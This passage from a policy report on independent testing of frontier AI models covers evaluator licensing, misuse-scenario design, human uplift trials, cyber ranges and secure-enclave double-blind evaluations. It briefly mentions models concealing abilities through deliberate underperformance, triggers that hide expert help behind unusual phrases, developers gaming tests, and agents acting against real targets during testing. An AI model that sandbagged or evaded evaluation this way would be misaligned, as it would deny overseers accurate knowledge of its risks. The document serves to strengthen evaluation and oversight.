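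Licensing would only partly protect the testers from political pressure. An official who wanted a particular verdict would have to pressure an outside firm, perhaps several. But the Commerce Department would grant the licences and could revoke them, and the Commerce Secretary would still issue the order to stop a model. It would help more if someone other than the person who acts on the finding wrote it down. A minister or secretary could still overrule the testers, but would know that the disagreement was on record.

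Critics of government testing worry most about delay. Sexton contrasts AI models, which appear every few months, with regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can take years to act. CAISI has been faster than that comparison suggests, finishing its extra tests of GPT-5.6 in less than two weeks. The greater danger is probably that CAISI will be too small to meet a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology describes one framework that would let developers release a model if CAISI ran out of time, so an understaffed agency would in practice approve models by default.

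All the bills would be slow to start. Hashim and colleagues call time the SAFE draft's biggest problem, because most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would hardly have been quicker. It allowed 180 days for writing the licensing rules, then gave developers up to a year after the first suitable licence. That also adds up to about 18 months, even if the Under Secretary issued that licence on the day the rules appeared.

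Legitimacy is harder to judge. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other organisations sent Senate leaders a letter asking for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026). The letter did not insist that civil servants run the tests. It is reasonable to care more about who writes the rules than about who runs the tests, and a private evaluator may seem legitimate if it applies a government standard but not if it applies its own. A public agency has the better claim in principle, because voters can eventually remove the people in charge of it, but CAISI loses much of that advantage while it publishes nothing.

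Government testing makes more sense for people who mainly fear that companies will capture their auditors, and licensing for those more worried about White House interference. In 2026 there is good evidence for both fears, which is a reason to divide the work. A public agency could write and run the few tests that need classified knowledge. Licensed evaluators could run the rest, and the agency could repeat some of them.

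Dividing the work that way still requires a capable agency. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private firms instead of paying CAISI to run the tests, because "the tests don't exist yet" and someone has to invent them quickly. That is a good reason to involve many inventors, but not to underfund CAISI, because officials who can't test a model themselves can't tell a good private test from a bad one. Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year whichever arrangement it chooses, and Policy Gradients also calls for the government to keep a strong measurement team of its own.

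### How accreditation works

Accreditation means that a public authority, or a body it recognises, approves a private evaluator against stated requirements, keeps checking it and can withdraw approval. The United States already does this for imported food. Under the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, the FDA recognises accreditation bodies, which accredit private certifiers to audit foreign farms and factories. A certificate can help an importer qualify for faster entry, and the FDA can demand one for food it considers risky. The FRONTIER Act would leave out the accreditation bodies and have the Under Secretary license evaluators directly.

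Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an evaluator applying for a license would submit a plan covering its proposed benchmarks and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would get faults corrected, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary, advised by expert panels on particular risks, would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. Since each applicant proposes its own methods, two licensed firms could test the same model differently and get results that can't be compared. Requiring every licensed firm to run a few tests written by the government would fix that.

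The next step should be a proficiency test, in which the applicant evaluates a model and the authority compares its findings with known results. The bill's licensing requirements include qualifications but no practical exam, though the Under Secretary could add one by regulation. In AI, a practical exam matters more than credentials because a weak evaluator usually fails by missing things. CAISI could give every applicant the same version of Heron, after establishing that it helps beginners with locks and that a certain kind of request gets past its refusals. An applicant that reported no uplift and solid refusals would fail.

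To limit conflicts of interest, the bill would require firms to report their sources of funding and audit the ties of their own staff and leaders. For a separate yearly audit of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, it would bar the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other or making payment depend on the result. AI testing could also borrow a rule from the food programme, under which an individual auditor must generally wait 13 months before returning to certify the same plant. Rotation would be harder in AI because there are so few specialists, and each new auditor would need time to learn the developer's systems.

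Neither scheme stops the developer from paying its own evaluator. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that a public body act as broker, negotiating access on the evaluator's behalf and seeing the contracts. That body could also choose the evaluator and collect the fee from the developer, so that the evaluator would have to satisfy only the public body.

Somebody has to check a licensed evaluator's work without much warning. Food certifiers must audit unannounced, send the FDA their reports on certification audits within 45 days, and tell it immediately about any serious danger to health. Accreditation bodies also watch a sample of auditors at work. For AI, CAISI could rerun one test in ten, or test a released model through an ordinary customer account to see whether it behaves like the version the evaluator received.

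The July bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a firm's licence if the firm misleads the government about its plan, departs from the plan badly enough to impair its work, loses its independence, neglects its legal duties or relies on methods that technology has made obsolete. A firm also loses its licence if a model it verified lacks adequate protection, unless the firm had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer ignored. Similarly, the food law requires the FDA to withdraw a certifier's accreditation when food it approved causes a serious outbreak, unless an investigation clears the certifier.

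That last rule works better for food than it would for AI. Food poisoning is common, so a careless certifier is likely to be found out. The catastrophes covered by the FRONTIER Act, which involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, are very rare. A careless AI evaluator could collect fees for years before one happened, and revoking its licence then would be too late to prevent the harm. Freedman wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", but for such rare disasters the authority has to rely on planted faults and repeated tests instead. It must also be willing to revoke licences. If only three firms hold them, revoking one could leave a developer with no assessor, so officials may find reasons to give the firm another chance.

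The food programme has a discouragingly short record. The FDA recognised the first accreditation body in 2018, seven years after the law was signed, and few importers joined the fast-entry scheme in its early years. Participation was mostly voluntary and the reward was small. A compulsory AI scheme would have enough customers, but it could easily be as slow to find qualified evaluators.

Accreditation has to prevent the kind of failure seen in private food audits outside the programme. In July 2011 an auditor gave Jensen Farms, a Colorado melon grower, a score of 96 out of 100. Within weeks, people began falling ill from listeria traced to its cantaloupes, and the outbreak killed 33. The auditor worked for a subcontractor of the firm that Jensen had hired. The FRONTIER Act deals sensibly with this weakness in subcontracting. The licensed firm would stay fully responsible for a subcontractor's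 work, and the subcontractor would have to meet the same rules on skill and conflicts of interest.

### Illinois in 2028

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). California took a lighter approach, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. The same report says that California needs more capacity for evaluation.

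An annual audit can reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised, or that its staff ignored a bad result, which should make developers more careful before the next launch. But an audit can't replace testing before release, because a company that releases several models a year will have launched most of them by the time the auditor arrives.

For a while it was unclear whether the Illinois duty would survive until 2028, because Trahan's office named SB 315 among the laws that the July version of the FRONTIER Act was meant to override. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, which they call a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. Even if Congress passes nothing, developers will need auditors for Illinois, and those auditors will come from the same few organisations that already work for developers, CAISI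 and the European Commission.

Some of the preparation requires no new law. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, already uses proficiency tests to accredit private laboratories in other fields through its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program. NIST could open a similar programme for AI evaluators in 2027, which would give Illinois developers some independent evidence of which auditors can do the work.

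## Who writes the misuse scenarios, and how?

A skilled, independent and licensed evaluator can still get a useless result if the scenario behind the test is wrong. For example, the attacker in the scenario may already know everything the model could teach, or the test may measure help with a step that was never an obstacle to attackers.

Developers, the UK institute, the European Commission's contractors and the American agencies behind the classified cyber benchmark all write scenarios. The fullest public instructions come from NIST, which issued the second draft of its voluntary guideline on misuse risk in January 2025. Werner (2024) still called the guideline a draft in a March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*.

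### From an attacker to a threshold

The writers start by choosing an attacker and a harm. For biological and chemical weapons, NIST suggests three kinds of attacker outside governments: an organised violent group with some money and perhaps a laboratory, a scientist with a doctorate or similar experience, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. The writers also decide how much time the attacker has, what materials the attacker can get and how well the attacker uses AI models.

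NIST would have the writers choose between scenarios by considering how bad the harm would be, how much the model adds to what the attacker could already do, and how likely the model is to get the attacker past a real obstacle. A professional gang steals a lot of bicycles, but Heron may not help it much. The scenario with the beginner outside the railway station may therefore matter more, even though any one beginner does less damage.

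Next, the writers break the route to harm into stages and look for the ones that stop most attackers. Suppose that 80% of beginners without Heron recognise the lock. Half of those choose a suitable tool, a quarter of those open the lock in time, and 80% of those manage to sell the bicycle. Overall success is the product:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.08, or 8%

If Heron helped every beginner to recognise the lock, overall success would rise only to 10%. If it raised the success rate for opening the lock from 25% to 75%, overall success would triple to 24%. The testers should therefore concentrate on opening the lock. They also need to look for ways around a difficult stage, since a thief who can't open the lock may unscrew the bicycle stand.

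NIST also lists barriers unrelated to skill. Some are operational, such as money, premises and suppliers who check their customers, and others are motivational. A model that makes a difficult project look manageable could encourage someone who would otherwise not have tried, and a test of skill would miss this. NIST suggests that trials also measure changes in volunteers' confidence and motivation.

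In cyber scenarios the attacker is often already competent, and the model may mainly increase the number of attacks. In NIST's example, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of each operation, so an operation takes 80% as long and the attacker can attempt 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. The increase could be smaller, because the extra targets may be harder to break into, or larger, because quicker attacks may attract new attackers. A model can also raise the success rate of each attack or let less skilled people attempt one.

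The writers then need a safe stand-in for each important stage. NIST's options range from a close match to the real task, to a harmless task that needs the same skills, to a much simpler task. A simple task is useful mainly when the model fails it, because a model that can't do the easy version probably can't help with the hard one. Simple tasks become less useful as models improve, and NIST notes that leading models already match human experts on many of them. The AI Security Institute wants specialists to help check that each stand-in represents the dangerous task.

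The writers then choose the comparison group. NIST recommends comparing a model with the tools attackers already have, including existing AI models. This helps show whether one more model adds risk, but it can hide a steady increase in risk over several models. Suppose each new version of Heron makes beginners 1.5 times as successful as the previous version did. No version would reach the threshold ratio of 3, yet after four versions beginners would be about five times as successful as they were without AI. Evaluators should therefore also keep a comparison group without AI.

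They must also draw out the model's best performance by improving the prompts, training the model further or giving it software tools. In joint American and British pilot studies, models did better on DNA and protein tasks when they could run code and use specialist software. The AI Security Institute keeps the tasks it uses for this tuning separate from the ones it scores, to avoid overestimating what the model can do. For a scenario with an inexperienced attacker, it also suggests taking prompts from recorded sessions with inexperienced users. An evaluator with enough time should report both what a beginner typically gets from the model and the most that anyone got.

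Finally, before anyone sees a result, the writers need to choose the threshold and decide how certain the result must be. In the invented trial, 20 of 40 beginners succeeded with Heron and 4 of 40 without it, a ratio of 5. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios compatible with the data, runs from about 1.9 to 13. A developer might correctly say that nobody has proved the ratio is above 3, and a regulator that nobody has proved it is below 3, so they have to agree beforehand on who must prove what. For severe harms, it makes more sense to require proof that the model is below the threshold, which also fits NIST's advice to err on the side of caution when results conflict.

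### What each contributor knows

Intelligence agencies know the most about attackers, including who has tried, what they wanted and where they got stuck. NIST expects government to share some of this knowledge with companies as threat profiles, because there have been few biological or chemical attacks for anyone else to study. The agencies usually know much less about what a new model can do.

Staff at weapons laboratories know which steps go wrong in practice and can judge whether a stand-in task needs the same skills as the real one. However, experts like them often find it hard to predict what will stop a beginner.

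Public-health specialists can describe what would happen after an attack. In comments on NIST's first draft, two American nonprofits, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society, suggested that epidemiologists could use their knowledge of how diseases spread to assess biological and chemical threats. Epidemiologists' advice could change which scenario gets priority, since an illness that doctors recognise and treat within days is less alarming than one that spreads unnoticed.

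Cyber specialists can do more of their work in public. Defenders already publish catalogues of attackers' methods and estimates of what attacks cost, and NIST recommends using both. Specialists also know what defences an attacker would face, which a scenario based only on the model's abilities would leave out.

Developers know how they trained the model, what tools it can use and what people asked of earlier versions, but they also want to launch it. Outside researchers have less to gain from a reassuring result. In its comments on the second draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) urged NIST to encourage developers to consult independent experts when they write threat profiles. It also wanted social scientists involved, because they are better placed than engineers to find out how the likely attackers behave. Engineers might build a scenario around the most sophisticated attack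 a model could support, even though most criminals would prefer a routine one that makes money.

### What secrecy costs

*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, from Tech Policy Press, argues that the secrecy around the American cyber benchmark undermines public trust. The secrecy could also make the scenarios worse, because only people with clearances can correct mistakes in them. Many of those people will have worked in the same agencies and read the same reports. If they all believe that beginners cannot get past a certain stage, nobody will write a test for that stage. They will also tend to start with the groups and methods their agency already tracks, which is sensible, but a model's main effect might be to create attackers no agency has heard of.

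The public comments on NIST's guideline show what a closed group could miss. According to Werner, NIST drew on feedback from more than 70 experts for its second draft. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security welcomed that draft's new appendix on chemical and biological misuse in its comments, *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), but found several gaps in the appendix. The center wanted more attention to well-meaning researchers who cause harm by accident, and to chatbots that help non-experts use specialised biological AI models.

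The center also warned that the guideline could cause harm, because developers might feel pressure to confirm in a laboratory that a model's dangerous answer was correct. It wanted NIST to recommend plainly that developers not run close-match tests on the synthesis of dangerous, transmissible agents, because such tests risk accidents and could leave behind instructions for misuse. People trying to make a test as realistic as possible could easily overlook these risks.

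Other commenters had different priorities. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) thought methods for measuring misuse risk were too immature to support some of the first draft's recommendations, and wanted NIST to label those recommendations "aspirational". In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the Center for Data Innovation (2024) asked for a way to report misuse after release. Such reports would especially help scenario writers, who otherwise have to guess how attackers use AI.

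The main argument for secrecy is that a realistic scenario contains information nobody should publish. The AI Security Institute says that detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might follow them. Even the Center for Democracy & Technology accepts that developers may be unable to share some of this information safely with outsiders. A good scenario would show an attacker which stage is hardest and which workaround experts worry about most. It could also reveal how much an agency knows about a particular group.

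This is a convincing reason to keep the details of a scenario secret, but not everything about it. NIST suggests that organisations could publish their general framework, the broad types of attacker, the factors they use to rank scenarios and how they choose their experts. It advises more caution with detailed scenarios, risk estimates for particular scenarios, newly discovered routes to harm and information about specific pathogens. The agencies behind the American cyber benchmark could publish a similar outline without revealing any tasks. Readers could then see, for example, whether the benchmark covers beginners or only professional hackers.

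Reviewers with clearances could check the rest, provided they come from several fields and did not help write it. Charnock and colleagues argue that outside evaluators who see a company's internal results and methods can expose blind spots and badly chosen thresholds. Outside reviewers who see an agency's results and methods could probably do the same.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published test of a biological scenario with human participants. Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions.

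Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use AI as well. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the separate safety filters that normally screen conversations. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI.

The participants had five tasks that together modelled how someone might make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless research virus as a stand-in. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Before the trial began, the researchers registered the main outcome, which was completion of the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

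Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The secondary results looked better for AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7% to 62.5%. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 smaller steps across the four main tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

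After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It gave an estimated ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% chance that the true ratio lay between 0.74 and 2.62. Hong and colleagues concluded that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase the number of beginners who completed complex laboratory procedures, but did give a modest benefit. They also concluded that models' high scores on biology questions may overstate how much they help beginners in a laboratory.

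The models gave usable step-by-step advice on growing cells, but often gave the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and heavier AI users did no better at growing cells.

The trial also showed that experts can badly misjudge how hard each stage is. After consulting experts and running a pilot, the researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. In a separate survey, specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted 12% and 27%. All four figures were far too high. Yet growing cells was much easier than people had expected, given that scientists usually learn it from a mentor. A panel writing scenarios in secret could easily have made the same mistakes and concentrated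 its tests on the wrong stage.

The trial left out getting materials and setting up a laboratory, and some tasks were simpler than the real ones. The models are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Two of the trial's funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The researchers say the funders had no authority over the design. They had also registered the main outcome publicly, so changing it unnoticed would have been hard.

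### How large an effect could the trial miss?

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect that really exists. Suppose that 5% of beginners succeed without AI, and evaluators want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%. They use an ordinary two-sided test, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. A simple formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

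n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI (0.05) and p₂ the rate with it (0.20). The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.2075 / 0.0225, or about 72, and a slightly more exact version gives about 75, which is almost the size of the groups in the trial.

A trial of this size would therefore probably detect a fourfold rise, but it could easily miss a smaller one. To detect a doubling from 5% to 10% with the same power, evaluators would need about 435 people in each group. With 75 in each group, they would detect that doubling only about one time in five.

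Hong and colleagues had calculated that 75 people per group would give them 90% power, but they expected much higher success rates. Using the low rate they actually saw in the internet group, they estimated that they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (successes divided by failures), which would raise that group's success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. They put the chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise the rate to about 17%, at 73%. Their main test was only for an improvement, so it was somewhat more sensitive than the two-sided test above.

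A developer with a threshold ratio of 3 could find the trial mildly reassuring, since the upper end of the interval is 2.62. If the threshold were 2, the trial could not show whether the true ratio was above or below it. When the harm is an epidemic, even a doubling from 5% to 10% would be very serious.

Evaluators who can't recruit hundreds of people can still learn more by recording partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did. NIST also suggests looking closely at the best performers. The average volunteer may gain little while a few gain a great deal, and a successful attacker is more likely to resemble them.

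### Question sets, cyber ranges and human trials

Beginners can look much more capable when they only have to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices computer-based biology tasks from eight sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets where the researchers had results from experts, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

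Both studies used models from around mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer models can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that people can often copy a good answer from a screen but still have to carry out a laboratory procedure themselves. The study by Zhang and colleagues also had weaknesses, since only ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions and a few found some of the questions online. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so a model's own score on a question set can overstate how well a beginner would do with its help.

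Cyber tests have a different problem, because the model can now do most of the work itself. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, describe this in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. In an earlier RAND study, people had eight hours to solve capture-the-flag exercises with the best chatbots of August 2025. AI gave them no significant uplift, and they almost never solved the harder exercises.

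The researchers then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple instructions and very little human help. The attacker in the earlier scenario had to understand a chatbot's advice and act on it, but an attacker now mainly has to know how to install an agent.

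A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model can attempt a whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute's range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and completed an average of 22 steps. But the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

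In the same tests, Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It completed both ranges in later testing, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The AI Security Institute and Sperisen and colleagues both call for ranges with active defenders, which would be more realistic. But RAND expects these to be much more complex and expensive to build, and their difficulty would depend on how good the defenders were. Realism can also be risky, as the AI Security Institute found in July when agents on its ranges acted against real targets.

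| | Question sets | Cyber ranges | Human trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low once experts have written the questions | High to build, much lower to rerun | High every time |
| Speed | A few days | Usually days | Weeks or months |
| Closeness to real misuse | Low, since they mostly test knowledge | Good for poorly defended networks | Best for tasks people must do by hand |
| Likeliest mistake | Treating a good answer as a completed task | Treating an undefended network as a defended one | Missing a real but modest effect |

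Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues spent a total of about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, and the results appeared six months after the last session. No developer will repeat such a trial before every launch. The AI Security Institute suggests using human trials to work out what level of ability should cause concern, then tracking ability with cheaper automated tests. Similarly, NIST suggests that an organisation running a laboratory trial every year could base its automated questions on the abilities that proved critical in the trial.

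NIST also says that if a new model scores well below one that has already been through a human trial, its developer might reasonably conclude, without another trial, that the risk is manageable. This works for smaller developers and for models well behind the frontier. A new frontier model will usually score higher than any model already used in a human trial, so its developer can't rely on this comparison.

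## How can a secret test be run on a secret model?

To run the test, someone has to put the evaluator's tasks and the developer's model on the same computer. The evaluator wants to keep the tasks secret from the developer, who doesn't want to hand over the model. Whoever runs a computer can normally inspect everything on it, so one side usually has to trust the other.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define this conflict precisely. Let P_D be the information the developer wants to keep private, and R_E the information the evaluator needs from the developer. P_E and R_D are the same things the other way round. A mutual privacy problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

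P_D ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_D ≠ ∅

For Heron, the first overlap includes the helpful-only version, which the developer guards and the Lock Institute needs. The second overlap is less obvious. The developer needs assurance that the Institute is testing Heron and not copying it, and the easiest way to get that is to read the Institute's queries, though it has no other real need to read questions about locks. A good arrangement would give the developer that assurance without showing it the queries.

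Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger to the Volkswagen scandal. Volkswagen's cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran their emission controls properly only during the test. An AI developer could cheat much more easily, since it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the system throughout.

### Four places to run the test

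Most outside evaluators send their questions to the developer's systems through an online interface. They have to trust the developer's promise not to record the questions, and Bucknall and colleagues doubt that outsiders could verify that the promise is kept. As a precaution, the creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

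Hurel and colleagues, however, recommend that developers log evaluators' sessions and review their query patterns, to catch anyone using the answers to build a copy of the model. The UK institute and the European Commission want such logging switched off. A reasonable compromise would let the developer see how many queries arrive and when, but not what they contain, since copying a model usually takes far more queries than testing it.

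The developer can instead send the model to a government facility. The test questions then stay with the government, which makes this the natural choice for a test built on classified knowledge. The developer has to trust the facility's security, its staff and its access logs, which the American framework reportedly requires it to keep. A model can leak once it leaves its owner's control. Hurel and colleagues point out that after Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023, the complete model ended up on a public file-sharing network.

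A private body could fill the same role. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, describes a trusted third party that receives both the model and the test unencrypted and runs the test on the model. This needs no new technology, but the developer and the test's owner must both trust the third party completely. Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to resist using an intermediary because they would lose some control over the evaluation.

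The developer and the tester can also put the model and the test in a *secure enclave*, protected hardware that runs a program without revealing its contents to the machine's owner. Both sides must then trust the chip's maker and a program they have both approved, but they need to trust each other much less.

Finally, evaluators can work inside the company. This protects the developer's secrets well. Brundage and colleagues suggest, for example, that only a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Working inside the company protects the test much less, because the test still runs on the company's machines. Bucknall and colleagues make the same objection to most proposals for deeper access, because if the weights never leave the developer's servers, evaluators have to send their questions there.

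| Where the test runs | What the developer must trust | What the evaluator must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's systems | The evaluator won't copy the model or leak a way past its safeguards | The developer won't record the questions or substitute another model |
| Government facility | Officials will keep the model secure and delete it afterwards | The developer has delivered the right model, in working order |
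| Secure enclave | The chip, the approved program and the company hosting the machine | The same, and that the developer has supplied the right model |
| Inside the company | Visiting evaluators will respect confidentiality | The company's staff and machines won't capture the test |

### What an evaluator can miss at each level of access

Where a test runs doesn't determine how closely the evaluator can examine the model. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine access to the model, information about it and time. These levels are separate from the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, which grade a whole audit.

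At AL1, the evaluator has "black-box" access, which means it can send the model prompts and read its answers but cannot look inside it. The evaluator can also use the helpful-only version and versions from earlier in training, read the model's written reasoning, and switch its filters on and off. It also learns which dangerous topics the training data covered. But nobody can try every prompt, so the result depends heavily on which ones the evaluator thinks of. If Heron gave expert advice only when a question contained an unusual phrase, an AL1 test would probably miss it. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators at this level to find mainly the obvious weaknesses.

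AL2, or "grey-box" access, lets the evaluator retrain the model on its own data, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't. The evaluator can also see how the filters respond and what probability the model assigns to each next word. Suppose the Institute wants to know how often Heron names the right tool in a one-word answer. With AL1 access, it might ask 100 times and get the right tool 10 times, which is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 17%. With AL2 access, it could read the probability directly from one query.

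An AL2 test can still miss an ability that the model conceals, because the evaluator cannot examine the model's internal activity for signs of deliberate underperformance. The evaluator may also be unable to tell reasoning from memory. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in a technical drawing language. The drawing looked impressive, but less so given that the training data might contain many similar ones.

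AL3 is "white-box" access. The evaluator can inspect and change the model's internal activity, retrain it towards a goal the evaluator chooses, and read the developer's full internal test reports. Researchers have used such methods on open models to find harmful behaviour that they missed when they could only read the answers. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model as of January. Even with AL3 access, an evaluator who understood Heron's internals very well might still not know whether a beginner could open the lock.

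AL1 and AL2 both require at least 20 business days, which the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations, and AL3 requires more. The UK institute had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, too few even for AL1. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly within developers' reach today. That seems right for the technical access, but testers may find it harder to get the extra time, because it delays a launch.

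Deeper access also lets a careless or dishonest evaluator do more damage. Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, since someone could use it to remove safeguards or plant a hidden fault. Enclaves might reduce this risk too. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, is working with Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on a design that would allow limited white-box tests without letting the weights out.

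### How an enclave can keep both secrets

An enclave depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into a chip. The chip uses them to sign statements, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, so a technician who pulled out the memory would find only scrambled data. The key disappears when the enclave stops.

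The other ingredient is a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can create a second file with the same fingerprint. As each layer of software loads, the enclave records its fingerprint, and the chip signs the list to produce a report called an *attestation*. Someone far away can use this report to check which program is running before sending it any secrets.

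Suppose the Lock Institute has 200 secret questions for Heron. The test could run like this:

1. The Institute adds a long random number to its file of questions and publishes the fingerprint of the result. Without the random number, someone who had guessed the questions could confirm the guess by calculating the fingerprint.
2. The developer publishes the fingerprint of Heron's weights.
3. Both sides read and approve the program that will ask the questions, mark the answers and release the score.
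4. The enclave starts. Each side sends it a new random number, and the chip returns an attestation that includes this number, the program's fingerprint and a public key for sending encrypted files. The new number proves that nobody is replaying an old report.
5. Each side checks the attestation and sends in its encrypted secret. The program calculates the fingerprints of the questions and the weights, and stops if either differs from the published one.
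6. The program runs the test and releases a signed statement that the model with this fingerprint scored 164 out of 200 on the test with that fingerprint. The enclave then shuts down and erases its contents.

The Institute can't change the questions after seeing the score, because the fingerprint would no longer match. If it later retires the test, it can publish the questions and the random number, and anyone can confirm that these were the questions Heron answered.

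Step 3 is difficult because the software that runs a model may also be a trade secret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting each side hide parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only basic functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data out of the enclave, so each side can be fairly confident that the other's hidden code isn't leaking its secrets.

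The parties also have to agree on how much information leaves the enclave. Releasing only a score reveals very little, but then a program has to mark the answers, and it can do so reliably for only certain kinds. If experts have to judge whether Heron's instructions would work, the answers must leave the enclave too, at least in encrypted form for the evaluator to read.

### Two trials and what they cost

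OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, ran the first trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. The trial was a rehearsal with public materials. GPT-2, an old and freely available model, stood in for Anthropic's secret one, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*).

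With everyone on one call, preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The evaluator could see the model's architecture but not its weights. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) points out that Anthropic could, in turn, read the code the institute used to question the model.

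The first trial with real secrets followed in 2026. Google DeepMind announced it that August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, the auditing institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on questions that no model had processed before. The questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and covered weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test, using its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers. In AVERI's test, the answers themselves left the enclave, rather than only a score, and AVERI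 decrypted them for its staff to judge.

Trask and colleagues report that enclaves add less than 5% to the computation required, a figure that comes from NVIDIA, which makes the chips. Neither trial's report gives a monetary cost. Both reports identify people's time as the main resource used, and in the 2026 trial most of it went to legal agreements and code review.

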